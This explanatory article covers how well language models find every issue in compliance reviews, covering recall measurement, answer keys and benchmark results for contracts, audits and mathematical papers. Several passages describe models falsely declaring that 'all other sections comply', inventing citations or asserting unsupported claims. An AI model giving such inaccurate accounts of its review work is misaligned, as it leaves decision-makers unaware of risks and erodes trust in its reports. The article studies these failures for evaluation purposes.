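# Language models as compliance reviewers and the findings they silently omit

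## What is a silently omitted finding?

A compliance review checks documents against a standard, such as a statute, a regulator's guidance, a security norm or a company's own rulebook, and reports where they fall short. Lawyers, auditors and safety engineers have traditionally done this work, but many organisations now give part of it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model returns a list of problems, and somebody acts on it. A silently omitted finding is a problem in the documents that is missing from the list, with nothing in the list to indicate the omission.

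### The steps of a review

To set up a compliance review, someone chooses a standard, breaks it into requirements (for example, that a supplier must report a data breach within 72 hours) and gathers the documents that should meet them. The reviewer, human or model, checks the documents against the requirements and records each violation, gap, inconsistency or missing provision as a *finding*. A usable finding contains the requirement, the passage and why the two do not match. A person then acts on the findings. For example, a lawyer reopens a clause, a security manager withdraws an access right, or a regulator writes to the applicant.

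The person who decides what to do about the findings usually works from the reviewer's list and not the documents, because the review is largely meant to spare them the reading. So if an issue is missing from the list, nobody fixes it or knowingly accepts the risk of leaving it in place.

### Contracts, security audits and reactor licences

Company lawyers have quickly adopted AI for contract review. In LegalOn's *The 2026 State of AI for In-House Legal*, a survey of 452 in-house legal professionals, 52% of teams were using or evaluating it, and active use had nearly quadrupled since 2024. Artificial Lawyer's *Inhouse Contract AI Use Accelerating* (2026) interprets the result as a sign that these tools are now normal for many in-house lawyers. However, LegalOn sells contract software, and the 52% figure combines teams that are only trying AI with teams that rely on it daily.

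*Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of frontier models, includes a test of routine review work called ContractScrub, which imitates the final check that lawyers make of a contract before the parties sign it. The model receives a full contract and one category of item to look for, and must return every instance with its location. Eight of the nine categories are kinds of drafting error, such as a capitalised term that the contract never defines or a reference to the wrong party, and the ninth is a list of defined terms. Nine lawyers with at least eight years of practice marked up the 44 contracts, recording the existing defects and inserting more, and arrived at 3,014 items in all.

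In a security audit, the documents are mostly evidence that a company follows its own rules. An auditor working to SOC 2, an American standard for firms that hold customers' data, wants to see who has access to which systems, how the firm protects its data and how it controls changes to its software. *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes automated probes that collect such records and map each one to several standards, so the firm need not gather the same evidence for every audit. An auditor must also judge the evidence, and *ReCon* (2026) tests eight language models on this task. Acting as lead auditor, each model receives a company's policy evidence and must give a verdict of conformity or non-conformity, with reasons, on each of the 93 controls in the international standard ISO/IEC 27002.

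The American government is investing most visibly in nuclear licensing. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company NuScale spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of labour on getting one reactor design certified. During that process, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent it about 4,000 requests for additional information, which are formal questions to the applicant and serve as findings. A presidential order of May 2025 now limits the review of a new reactor to 18 months. Dave and colleagues propose that AI agents on both sides exchange these questions and answers while people keep the decisions that matter for safety, and they have built a working pilot. *Prometheus project selected for federal support* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that Prometheus, a project led by Idaho National Laboratory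 to speed up nuclear deployment with AI, will receive $60 million in federal funding over three years.

The regulator uses models too. The NRC's *How We Are Using AI* page lists the agency's own tool, SimplifAI, as deployed, and states that AI does not replace professional judgement. Its *Licensing Efficiencies* page mentions a pilot in which staff use an internal generative tool to review an application for a uranium enrichment plant. The NRC planned to extend AI to acceptance reviews, licensing and inspections in 2026. By June of that year, its chief data officer, Basia Sall, was crediting the technology with shorter reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). Shorter reviews are a gain only if reviewers still find what they used to find, and the time saved does not show whether they do.

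### Drafting, reviewing and judging

Reports of AI "doing compliance" mix several tasks. *Drafting* means writing the document that has to comply. *Reviewing* means searching a document for issues nobody has pointed out yet. *Judging* means deciding whether an issue someone has already raised is real. Silent omission is a failure of reviewing.

Much of the published work on language models in the nuclear field is about drafting documents. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used a tool built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already due for retirement, to write one chapter of a safety analysis for a test reactor. Experts at Idaho National Laboratory thought the chapter was an acceptable first draft and expected such drafts to save about half the usual effort. This result doesn't show whether the same tool could find the faults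 in a chapter someone else wrote.

In March, the Department of Energy (2026) announced a test in which an AI tool drafted a licensing document and did some reviewing. Gordian, made by the company Everstar, turned a preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into 208 pages of licensing text in one day, where a team would need four to six weeks. It also flagged information that the application would need but the source documents lacked. An expert then checked the output for accuracy, consistency and missing information. A department spokesperson told Nuclear News, in *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), that this flagging is an advantage because it brings up issues that several rounds of human review might otherwise miss. The department plans a separate "reviewing agent" to compare AI-written documents with the regulator's guidance. In *Draft Feasibility Assessment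 for Use of AI in Preparing Transportation Safety Analysis*, Carpenter-Graffy and Maheras (2026) propose a similar system for reports on moving small reactors. One set of tools would write the drafts, and review agents would score them against rules written by experts and present findings with sources and confidence levels. Both systems are still plans, but they show that the difficulty will move to review. Once a model writes the first draft, the experts' remaining work is largely review, and the plans would give part of that to models as well.

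*ReCon* is closer to a test of judging. The standard names 93 topics and the model judges each one, so it never has to identify a topic as relevant by itself. Each judgment is a closed check, meaning a question about one named item. The best of the eight models reached a balanced accuracy of 75%, where guessing would score 50%. Even a higher score would not show whether the model would consider all 93 topics if it were given the same policies and asked only what is wrong with them.

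### Two errors and two measures

A *silent omission* is a real issue that a review leaves out without any sign that it is missing. A *commission error* is something wrong that is written in the output, such as a false finding or an invented citation. If the model notes that it could not open Annex C, the issues in Annex C are still missing from the list, but the omission is not silent because the reader knows where to look. Deliberate withholding by a model is a separate subject.

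Precision and recall measure the two failures. *Precision* is the share of reported findings that are real issues, and *recall* is the share of real issues that the review reports. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026), a study of a model that pulls clauses out of contracts, describes both in everyday terms: such an assistant's usefulness depends on how many relevant passages it recovers and how much unnecessary text comes with them.

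Suppose a file holds 40 issues. The model lists 30 findings, of which 28 are real and 2 are false alarms.

- Precision is 28 divided by 30, or 93%.
- Recall is 28 divided by 40, or 70%.

Twelve issues are missing. The reader of the list has no way to see this, because the figure of 40 appears nowhere in it. The reader can work out the precision by checking the 30 findings one at a time. Recall needs a denominator that only somebody who already knew every issue could supply. The same list of 30 could have come from very different files:

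| Real issues in the file | Findings listed | Real findings | Precision | Recall | Issues missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 30 | 28 | 93% | 100% | 0 |
| 40 | 30 | 28 | 93% | 70% | 12 |
| 100 | 30 | 28 | 93% | 28% | 72 |

The reader has the same material in all three rows. High precision may even mislead, since a cautious model can achieve it by leaving out issues it is less sure of. If the model listed only the ten issues it was surest of in the 40-issue file, and all ten were real, precision would be 100% and recall 25%.

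Recall also gives every issue equal weight, although some matter more than others. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) examined over 1,200 licensing documents and found that 95% of the interactions between the regulator and applicants involved no blocking issue. Most questions are therefore routine, but a few can stop a project. A review with 70% recall might have missed only routine questions, or it might have missed the one that could stop the project.

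Public claims about these tools are often claims about recall, even when they don't use the word. Stephen Streiffer, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, said in Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025) that AI helps the regulator and the builder "make sure that there are no gaps in the safety analysis", with people doing the final validation. The Department of Energy wrote that Gordian had "comprehensively" identified what was missing. Taken literally, both statements describe 100% recall. Neither includes a count of the gaps that existed, so for now they are better read as descriptions of what the tools are meant to do.

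### Why one error is easier to catch

A commission error leaves something to check. If a finding refers to clause 14.2, the reader can open that clause, and if a draft cites a case, an opponent can look it up. That is largely how AI's invented citations became notorious. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York court rules on AI, cites a database with more than 2,293 recorded incidents. Engineers worry about the same type of error. Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear warn in *From Data to Evidence* that models drafting safety reports may write things that the applicant's documents do not support. In the Gordian test, the tool sometimes confused a parameter's safety limit with its normal operating range. An expert can catch either error by checking the sources.

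Williams argues that an omission leaves nothing in the output to point to, and that the only way to find one is to redo the work the tool was supposed to do. Williams is discussing drafted court papers that leave out a controlling precedent or a material fact, but the argument also applies to a list of findings. It is perhaps slightly overstated, since a person who rereads a tenth of the file may well find one of the twelve missing issues and learn that the list is incomplete. Still, someone has to repeat some of the search, and more proofreading of the list cannot replace that.

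If each check takes ten minutes, the reader in the example can test all 30 findings in five hours and remove the 2 false ones. The reader will find none of the 12 missing issues this way unless one happens to be next to a passage being checked. The corrected list probably also looks more trustworthy than before. People tend to look less where an automated aid has flagged nothing, a habit known as automation bias.

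One case falls between omission and commission errors. Suppose the model ends its list with "All other sections comply" when twelve issues remain. This is a commission error because the output contains a false statement. But the statement cites no passage, and testing it takes as much work as searching for the omissions.

Advice to "check the AI's output" therefore covers only part of the problem. Hodge (2026), in *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report*, reports that compliance teams that skip such checks are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine as teams that make them. The comparison does not establish that the checks prevent fines, as careful teams probably differ in other ways too. It also does not show what the teams were checking for. Klokner (2026), in *AI in the Audit Room*, adds that it is often internal audit that discovers AI errors,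 after the output has reached the board, a regulator or the public. Such accounts cover errors that somebody discovered, so an omission can stay out of them until the missed issue causes trouble.

### Wrong text and missing text

The issues come in two kinds, and the kind affects how a reviewer can find them. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a test of error detection in financial documents, has examples of both.

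Some issues consist of *wrong text that is present* in the document. For example, one contract cites regulations on government investment for the term "basic medical insurance", when it should cite the Social Insurance Law. A plan for a drinking-water project gives its duration as 180 hours instead of 180 calendar days. The reviewer reads the faulty words but may not recognise the fault.

Other issues consist of *required text that is missing*. The same test has a category for documents that lack a commonly required element, such as the criteria that bidders must meet. The reviewer has to know that the element belongs in the document, search for it and conclude that it is not there. Even a correct finding of this kind is harder to confirm than most, because there is no faulty passage to cite and the reader may have to search the whole document.

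Some missing text is noticeable from the text that remains. For example, a capitalised term without a definition, one of the ContractScrub categories, can prompt a search for the definition. A contract with no breach-notification clause may contain no such prompt. If the model then fails to report the missing clause, neither the contract nor the review shows that it is missing.

An empty answer can also be correct. When a lawyer asks a tool to extract a type of clause that the contract doesn't contain, the tool should return nothing. But it will also return nothing when it has overlooked a clause that is there. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* separately examines questions that have no answer, because a single overall score can hide how a tool behaves when there is nothing to find.

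Regulators have long dealt with missing text by specifying in advance what a document must contain. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, Nakanishi describes how the NRC handles requests to run an existing reactor at higher power. The agency's guidance divides the review into about 120 technical areas, spread over 17 branches. Before the detailed review, project managers check whether the application addresses the required elements, and a tool called SimplifAI now helps them do this. SimplifAI starts from a list that people wrote, whereas a model given only the application and asked to report anything missing must first work out what the application should contain.

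## How can recall be measured when nobody knows every issue?

Testers supply the denominator that recall needs by preparing a limited set of documents whose issues they have counted. The test has four steps:

1. Choose documents that resemble the ones the model will review.
2. Write an *answer key*, which is the list of issues that the test will treat as true.
3. Run the model and match its findings to the entries in the key.
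4. Count the entries that have a match and divide by the number of entries in the key.

The result is recall against the key. It equals recall against the real issues only if the key is complete and correct.

### Keys written by experts

The most direct way to make an answer key is to pay experts to read the documents. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *CUAD*, did this for 510 commercial contracts that many later tests have reused. Law students trained for 70 to 100 hours, then used more than 100 pages of rules to mark every clause in any of 41 categories, such as governing law or caps on liability. Three more annotators checked each mark. This produced 13,101 labelled clauses, and Hendrycks and colleagues conservatively value the work at over $2 million.

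The contracts in CUAD come from filings with the American securities regulator and are more complicated than most, so a score on them may not apply to a company's routine supplier agreements. The key also covers only the 41 categories, so it has no entry for two clauses that contradict each other on some other subject.

Experts also disagree about what the issues are. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) asked the model DeepSeek V3 to list the legal issues decided in Italian tax court judgments. Two specialists with doctorates in tax law agreed on guidelines, then separately listed the issues in the same 20 judgments. The first specialist found 47 issues, the second 37 and the model 30. Of the model's 30 issues, 28 were on both specialists' lists.

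- Against the first specialist, recall was 28 divided by 47, or 60%.
- Against the second specialist, recall was 28 divided by 37, or 76%.

The model's output was the same in both calculations. Neither specialist was careless, since the first list contained everything on the second plus ten more issues. Piccioli and colleagues attribute such differences to how finely each expert divides a judgment into separate questions. Across all 50 judgments in the study, recall was 75.5% when the key included every issue that either specialist had listed, and 84.1% when the key for the shared judgments included only issues that both had listed.

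The sample behind these figures is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 60% result runs from 42% to 85%. The prompt also asked for the main issues, "typically one or two", so the model may have left some out because it followed its instructions. Still, a compliance key has the same difficulty, because one lawyer may record a missing notice period and a missing notice address as one issue and another may record two.

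Experts sometimes disagree about whether an issue is real. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification--Code Alignment* (2026), experts voted on 24 reported mismatches between software and its documentation. The majority called 15 genuine and 7 false, and they tied on the other 2.

### Keys made of planted issues

Testers can avoid much of this disagreement by planting the issues themselves. For example, they can change a 72-hour notification period to 72 days, or delete the clause, and record the change so they know where the issue is and what the text should say. Planting also takes little work, because a model can do it. *When Does a Second Model Help* (2026) used 150 errors that a model had planted in 30 test artifacts.

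But the documents may already contain defects that are not in the key. *When Does a Second Model Help* counts a correct report of one of these as a false positive. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, show how misleading this can be. They planted false claims in source passages, had models answer questions from the altered passages, and had models check the answers against the originals. People reviewed 25 cases that the automatic scoring had treated as false alarms. None was a false alarm, and 22 were real errors other than the planted ones.

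Planted issues may also be easier to find than natural ones, which would make recall look too high. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tested 22 models on discrepancies between scientific papers and their code. It used 92 real discrepancies from user reports and reproducibility studies, and 543 planted by GPT-5. The best models found 46.7% of the real ones. GPT-5 found 70.0% of the planted ones, though it had the advantage of having written them. The models' scores on the two sets were closely correlated (0.94). A planted test can therefore rank models well while overstating how much they would find in real documents.

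For ContractScrub, the contract-checking test in *Thomson*, expert lawyers marked defects in contracts from CUAD and planted others so that each category had enough examples.

### Keys pooled from many reviewers

Another approach is to collect the findings of many reviewers, have people check them and put the real ones in the answer key. Testers of search engines have long used this method, which they call pooling. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the review of software changes. It began with 391 issues that human reviewers had raised during normal work. Six models then reviewed the same changes, and 80 engineers checked 2,145 of their comments. The final key had 1,505 issues, so the original reviewers had recorded about a quarter of the issues now known.

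An answer key pooled from several reviewers' findings favours those reviewers, because it lacks the issues that only a newcomer finds. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) measured this effect in document search by treating items that only one family of models had found as irrelevant, then ranking the systems again. Ten pairs of systems changed places on one dataset and none did on another. Checking the new items each time a system joined the test removed these errors.

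A pool of reviewers' findings leaves out any issue that every reviewer missed. Suppose a file has 40 issues, the pool contains 30 of them and a model finds 24, all in the pool. Measured recall would be 80% (24 of 30), although true recall is 60% (24 of 40). The overlap between reviewers' findings can help estimate how many issues the pool is missing, both in tests and in live reviews.

An incomplete key of any origin can distort precision and recall in opposite directions. Take the earlier example of a model that lists 30 findings, 28 of them real, in a file with 40 issues. Suppose the key contains only 25 of the 40, and the model found 22 of those:

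| | Against all 40 issues | Against the key of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that earn credit | 28 | 22 |
| Precision | 93% | 73% |
| Recall | 70% | 88% |

Six real findings are counted as false alarms, which lowers precision. Recall rises because the key in this example contains mostly easy issues. Such keys are probably common, since issues that are easy for the model are often easy for the people who write the key.

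### Deciding what counts as a match

Someone must also decide whether a finding and an entry in the key describe the same issue. The simplest rules compare words. Hendrycks and colleagues divide the number of distinct words the two passages share by the number of distinct words across both, and accept a match at 0.5 or above. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tested 19 models on CUAD, accepts an answer only if it covers the whole labelled passage. A model that returns two-thirds of a clause would pass the first rule but fail the second.

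Small details in these scoring rules can change the score by several points. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* corrected how its scoring program split words and handled the names of contract parties, and recall on the same saved outputs rose from 77.7% to 82.0%.

Word matching works badly when a model describes an issue in its own words. "Supplier has no deadline for reporting breaches" and "clause 9 lacks a notification period" could be the same finding but share no words. Many tests therefore use a *model judge*, a second language model that decides whether two descriptions match. Baumgärtner and Gurevych compared their judge's decisions with over 1,000 they had made by hand, and it reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 87.5%. Another model they tried reached only 70.0%. They suspect their chosen judge was lenient towards its own outputs.

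*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), a test of AI reviewers for scientific papers, counts a planted error as found only if a comment quotes text close to it and a model judge then agrees that the explanation identifies the same error. A vague complaint about the right paragraph therefore gets no credit. The method would need changes for missing clauses, where a reviewer has nothing to quote.

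### Missed clauses and wrong "no clause" answers

CUAD's test set has a question for each category in each contract, and about 70% of the questions have no matching clause. A model can miss a clause by returning the wrong passage or by answering "no related clause", which falsely reassures the reader.

Liu and colleagues count these false reassurances separately. GPT-4.1 gave them in 7.1% of test cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 1.1%, but Gemini had the lower F1 score (0.497 against 0.641). Gemma 3 4B, a small model, never wrongly answered "no related clause", but its F1 score was 0.188. A model can avoid this error by always returning some text, so the rate means little without a count of unnecessary answers.

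*Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* gives that count for an older text-extraction model. The model missed 471 of 2,643 labelled passages. It also returned text for 1,335 (45%) of the 2,938 questions for which the answer key had no clause. The model missed relatively few passages partly because it returned a lot of text, and combining the two numbers would hide this.

The result was the opposite for source-code escrow, where a third party holds a program's code. The system returned nothing for any of the 102 contracts, so it raised no false alarms but missed all five escrow passages in the only contract that had such a clause.

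### Turning the counts into one score

The F1 score balances precision and recall equally:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1's equal weighting of precision and recall can be wrong for compliance work. A model with 95% precision and 60% recall has an F1 of 0.74, and so does a model with 60% precision and 95% recall. In a file with 40 issues, the first model misses 16 issues and raises about one false alarm, while the second misses 2 and raises about 25. Liu and colleagues also report F2, which gives more weight to recall. The first model's F2 is 0.65 and the second's is 0.85. *Thomson* uses recall as the main score for ContractScrub because a lawyer can easily dismiss a wrong flag but cannot easily recover from a missed defect.

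Testers can also score the serious issues separately. If 4 of the 40 issues are serious and a model misses 12 issues, including 2 serious ones, its overall recall is 70% but its recall on serious issues is 50%. *FactReview* (2026), which evaluates AI reviews of research papers, calculates recall for all the claims in a paper and separately for the core claims. Separate scores matter more when the length of the review is limited. Two of the systems in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* report only their 5 to 10 most important comments, so they may score badly on overall recall even if they choose those comments well.

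How recall is averaged can change the result more than switching models would. Piccioli and colleagues obtained their 60% and 76% by pooling all the issues from the 20 judgments. When they calculated recall for each judgment and then averaged, the same outputs scored 83% and 90%. The model did well on most judgments but missed many issues in a few, and those few count for less when every judgment has equal weight. Averaging by category has a similar effect, since a category with three examples counts as much as one with three hundred. This may be useful if rare clauses matter, but a single error in a small category can move the score noticeably.

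Finally, a test needs a rule for documents that the model fails to finish. In the study of judgments, fewer than 5% of outputs did not follow the required format, and the researchers reran those cases until the outputs followed it. Rerunning is fair if users would do the same. Other testers may drop the failures. Suppose a model fails on 5 of 100 documents and finds 80% of the issues in the rest. If each document has the same number of issues, recall is 80% if the failures are dropped and 76% if they count as finding nothing. The gap would be larger if the model failed on the documents with the most issues, which may be the longest ones.

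### Automatic measures of comprehensiveness

Because answer keys are expensive, some researchers want a program to work out what an answer should have contained. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to do this. All three start from source texts that supposedly contain every relevant fact. A language model identifies which of those facts the answer covers, and the score is the share covered.

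- The *statement method* splits the sources and the answer into single facts, removes irrelevant ones and tests whether each source fact follows from the answer.
- The *question method* writes questions about the material, answers them once from the sources and once from the answer under test, and compares the results.
- The *end-to-end method* gives a model everything at once and asks it to list the covered and missing facts.

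Dejl and colleagues tested the methods on answers with known omissions and checked 50 results from each by hand. They found that 48% of the results were fully correct for the statement method, 66% for the question method and 88% for the end-to-end method, which is the simplest. However, the end-to-end method's performance depended more on which model ran it than the others' did.

Scores from the two methods can't be compared directly, however. On 500 questions from an internet forum, answers by the model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.71 with the question method and 0.83 with the end-to-end method, probably because the question method divides the sources into more facts, much as one tax specialist divided the judgments into more issues.

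These metrics also depend on the source texts being complete, because they cannot report a fact as missing if no source contains it. A language model does the checking, so it may overlook the same things as the model under test. In compliance review, the file often does not state a breach, so the checker would have to do the reviewer's task of comparing the file with the standard and inferring the breach.

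### Why 95% recall rarely means a complete review

Average recall can give a false impression of completeness even when it is measured perfectly. If a model finds each of 40 issues independently with probability 0.95, it finds 38 on average, but the chance that it finds all 40 is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. At 0.99 per issue, the chance is about 67%.

| Chance of finding each issue | All of 10 issues | All of 40 issues | All of 100 issues |
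|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 1.5% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 60% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 90% |

To have a 90% chance of finding all 40 issues, the model would need about a 99.7% chance of finding each one.

Real misses are not independent, so the chance of a complete review can be higher or lower than an estimate that assumes independence. If a model finds every issue in 95% of files and none in the other 5%, its average recall is 95% and so is its chance of a complete review. But if each file has 38 easy issues that the model finds and 2 that it always misses, average recall is still 95% and no review is ever complete.

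Testers can instead count the documents in which the model found everything in the key. *VL-DocIR* (2026), a test of searching long documents, includes such an all-or-nothing score. This kind of score needs a key with very few errors. People who audited 800 entries in the *VL-DocIR* key found problems in 54, including 17 that listed an unnecessary page. A search that returned every relevant page would still fail on one of those 17 entries if it left out the unnecessary page.

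## What share of the issues do current models find?

In recent tests, the best model's recall ranges from under 50% to 94%. The lowest result comes from reviews of single contract clauses and the highest from small packages of audit evidence, so long documents cannot be the only cause of missed issues. The tests also differ in what the models had to find and how the testers counted it.

### Drafting errors in full contracts

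ContractScrub, the test modeled on a lawyer's final check before signature, uses 44 contracts from CUAD, a collection compiled by Hendrycks and colleagues. CUAD's contracts cover 25 types and run from a few pages to well over a hundred. The lawyers who wrote ContractScrub's answer key marked up the contracts from scratch rather than relying on CUAD's labels.

Of the 3,014 items in the key, 1,505 belong to the lists of defined terms and 1,509 are errors, or about 34 per contract. The errors include 689 capitalised terms without a definition, 317 defined terms that lack their capital letter and 130 references to the wrong party. Each occurrence counts separately, so if an undefined term appears in four clauses, a model that reports it once has found one item out of four.

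The main score is the average of a model's recall in each of the nine categories. A model that finds 90% of the defined terms and 50% of the errors in each of the other eight categories would find 70% of all items but score 54%.

The abstract of *ContractScrub*, the 2026 conference paper that introduced the test, reports that only one frontier model scored above 0.60. *Thomson*, the Thomson Reuters model report, gives scores for 12 named models, some released as late as June 2026. Two scored above 0.60, and none came near 0.75. The table shows some of these scores alongside the same models' results on multiple-choice questions from the American bar exam.

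| Model | ContractScrub recall | Bar exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 93.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.7% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6% | 95.9% |
| Thomson 1.0 Large | 56.3% | 90.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 54.8% | 88.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.1% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 40.9% | 86.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 77.3% |

If GPT-5.4's recall were the same for every kind of error, it would miss about 12 of the 34 errors in an average contract. Its bar exam result does not reveal this, because an exam question directs the model to one legal problem, while checking a contract requires it to keep looking for small faults until it has found them all.

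Thomson Reuters built the test and also the model that came fourth in the table. That model started as Qwen3.5 397B, which scored 40.9%. A first stage of training, meant to change the model's values rather than its legal skills, raised the score to 55.4%, and all later training added less than one point. Some of the original model's misses may therefore have come from the way it answered rather than from failing to recognise the errors. This explanation is uncertain, because a smaller model showed no such jump after the same kind of training.

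### Planted gaps in audit evidence

Models did much better on small sets of audit evidence. *TrustBench* (Gurnaney, 2026) tested six models on 20 invented audit tasks, each about one SOC 2 control (a safeguard such as limits on who can log in to a system). For each task, the model received one to eight documents, such as policies, system settings, access logs and lists of departed employees, and wrote an audit report. Gurnaney planted compliance gaps in the documents, and harmless oddities that a careful auditor should dismiss.

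| Model | Recall | Precision | Findings per task | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94% | 47% | 9.6 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 63% | 7.3 | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 39% | 14.6 | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 50% | 8.7 | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 48% | 6.8 | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 38% | 7.2 | 44% |

Opus had the highest recall, but Sonnet had the highest overall score. Three-quarters of the tasks used F1, which lowers the score for every finding outside the answer key, and Opus reported more of these. Some were reasonable, such as the observation that an emergency approval sent as a private chat message left no audit trail. Gurnaney acknowledges that the scoring favours concise models over thorough ones, but argues that Sonnet's lead is partly genuine because it found every planted gap in 16 of the 20 tasks, which Opus did in fewer tasks.

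A buyer who chose by overall score would pick Sonnet and, on these numbers, lose little recall. But GPT-4.1 and Haiku tie on overall score even though GPT-4.1 missed 29% of the planted gaps and Haiku missed 10%, which is a large difference for anyone worried about omissions.

Gurnaney concludes that most frontier models find gaps easily and that the hard part is avoiding reporting too much. The results support this for small packages with few gaps. Multiplying precision by the number of findings and dividing by recall suggests roughly five planted gaps per task, compared with 34 errors in an average ContractScrub contract. The recall figures may also be too high, because a program credited a gap when the report contained enough of its keywords, and a long report has more chances to contain them.

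Performance also varied by subject. The models averaged 88% on change management but 46% on vendor management and 43% on risk assessment. They averaged below 28% on three of the tasks that required the most judgement. Each model attempted each task only once, so the gap between 92% and 94% recall could easily be due to chance.

### Every issue in a mathematical paper

A test of exhaustive review in mathematics covers the newest models. Its percentages should not be applied to contracts or audit files, because it does not test compliance. It does resemble an open compliance review in one important way, because the model has to search a long technical document for every issue without a list to work from.

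*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the test, MathErrataBench. Eleven models each received the full text of 200 preprints, which are papers posted online before formal publication, and listed the issues in them. The answer key has 717 issues. The K2-Horizon team identified most of them from corrections that the papers' authors made in later versions. An issue must be a mathematical defect, such as a proof step that does not follow, so typing errors do not count. A model judged which issues each list covered.

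| Model | All 717 issues | The 47 serious issues | Papers with every issue found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.4% | 95.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 83.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.8% | 80.9% | 24.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51.9% | 78.7% | 16.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.5% | 89.4% | 17.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 48.8% | 68.1% | 17.0% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 21.6% | 53.2% | 6.0% |

The four models not shown found between 30.7% and 36.8% of the issues. Every model found a larger share of the serious issues, those that authors cannot repair without a new proof or a major loss to the result. GPT-6 Astra missed 162 issues, but only 2 of the 47 serious ones. That is reassuring for a reader who mainly cares about the worst problems, but the model's list of issues was complete for fewer than half of the papers.

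Together, the 11 models found 645 issues, or 90.0%. None of them found the remaining 72, of which 57 were minor, 14 moderate and 1 serious. Only 32 issues were found by all 11 models.

GPT-6 Astra's lead needs some caution because it reported about 15 issues per paper, while the others reported 2 to 7, and the scoring didn't penalize extra findings. The key contains an average of 3.6 issues per paper, and GPT-6 Astra found about 2.8 of them, so about 12 of its 15 reports matched nothing in the key. Those may be real issues that the authors never corrected, or false alarms that a reader would have to check. In addition, three models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, ran at a medium reasoning setting, while the others ran at their maximum.

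Detection rates also varied by type of issue. The average model found 53% of broken proof steps, 44% of cases where a proof relied on a missing or unmet condition, and only 35% of exaggerated claims in the surrounding text. One paper, for example, claimed a faster rate of convergence in the text than its analysis had proved. To notice this, a model must compare a plausible sentence with what the rest of the paper establishes. Compliance reviewers make a similar comparison when they check a company's description of its controls against its records.

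### Legal risks in a single clause

Recall can be low even when the text is very short. *XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, 2026) builds a contract-review test from model contracts published by the Japanese government. In each of the 93 items, the language model acts for a start-up and receives a description of the deal and one clause proposed by the other side. It must list the risks, suggest points to negotiate and rewrite the clause. The answer key has three to six points per clause, all taken from the official commentary on the contracts.

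Claude Opus 5.5 covered 47.5% of the points. Open models, including several versions that Shin trained for Japanese law, covered 17% to 27%. Opus's score may be too high because Opus also condensed the commentary into the checklist and graded the answers.

In one example, a trademark licence included a clause to control the risk of cancellation. According to the commentary, anyone can apply to have the registration cancelled under Japan's Trademark Act if the licensee misuses the mark. Shin's model wrote a fluent review that left out this risk and instead raised missing royalties, an unclear contract term and weak quality control. It covered one of the three points in the key, while Opus covered all three.

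Without the adapter that Shin added for contracts, the same system scored 130 out of 175 on the multiple-choice section of the 2026 Japanese bar exam, above the average of 126.2 for successful human candidates. As with ContractScrub, a good exam score did not mean good performance in review.

To help the model find more issues, Shin also planted 26 kinds of one-sided terms, such as unlimited liability for one party, in sound clauses and trained the model on reviews of them. Its recall on the test stayed at about 24%. The planted faults were visible in the clause, while the commentary often concerned consequences for a start-up, such as a later sale of the company. Giving the untrained base model relevant statutes raised its recall from 24% to 27%, the best result for any open model.

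These percentages are best read as agreement with the official commentary. Another lawyer could raise valid points that the commentary omits, so a score of 47.5% does not necessarily mean Opus missed more than half of the real risks.

### Checks of one named item

LegalOn tested two OpenAI models on 494 closed checks, which don't require a search as the earlier tasks did. In each check, the model had to say whether a contract met a particular guideline. GPT-5.4 had a recall of 77.9% and got 98 decisions wrong. GPT-5.5 had a recall of 77.2% and got 113 wrong. LegalOn ran both models at a low reasoning setting, so both could probably do better.

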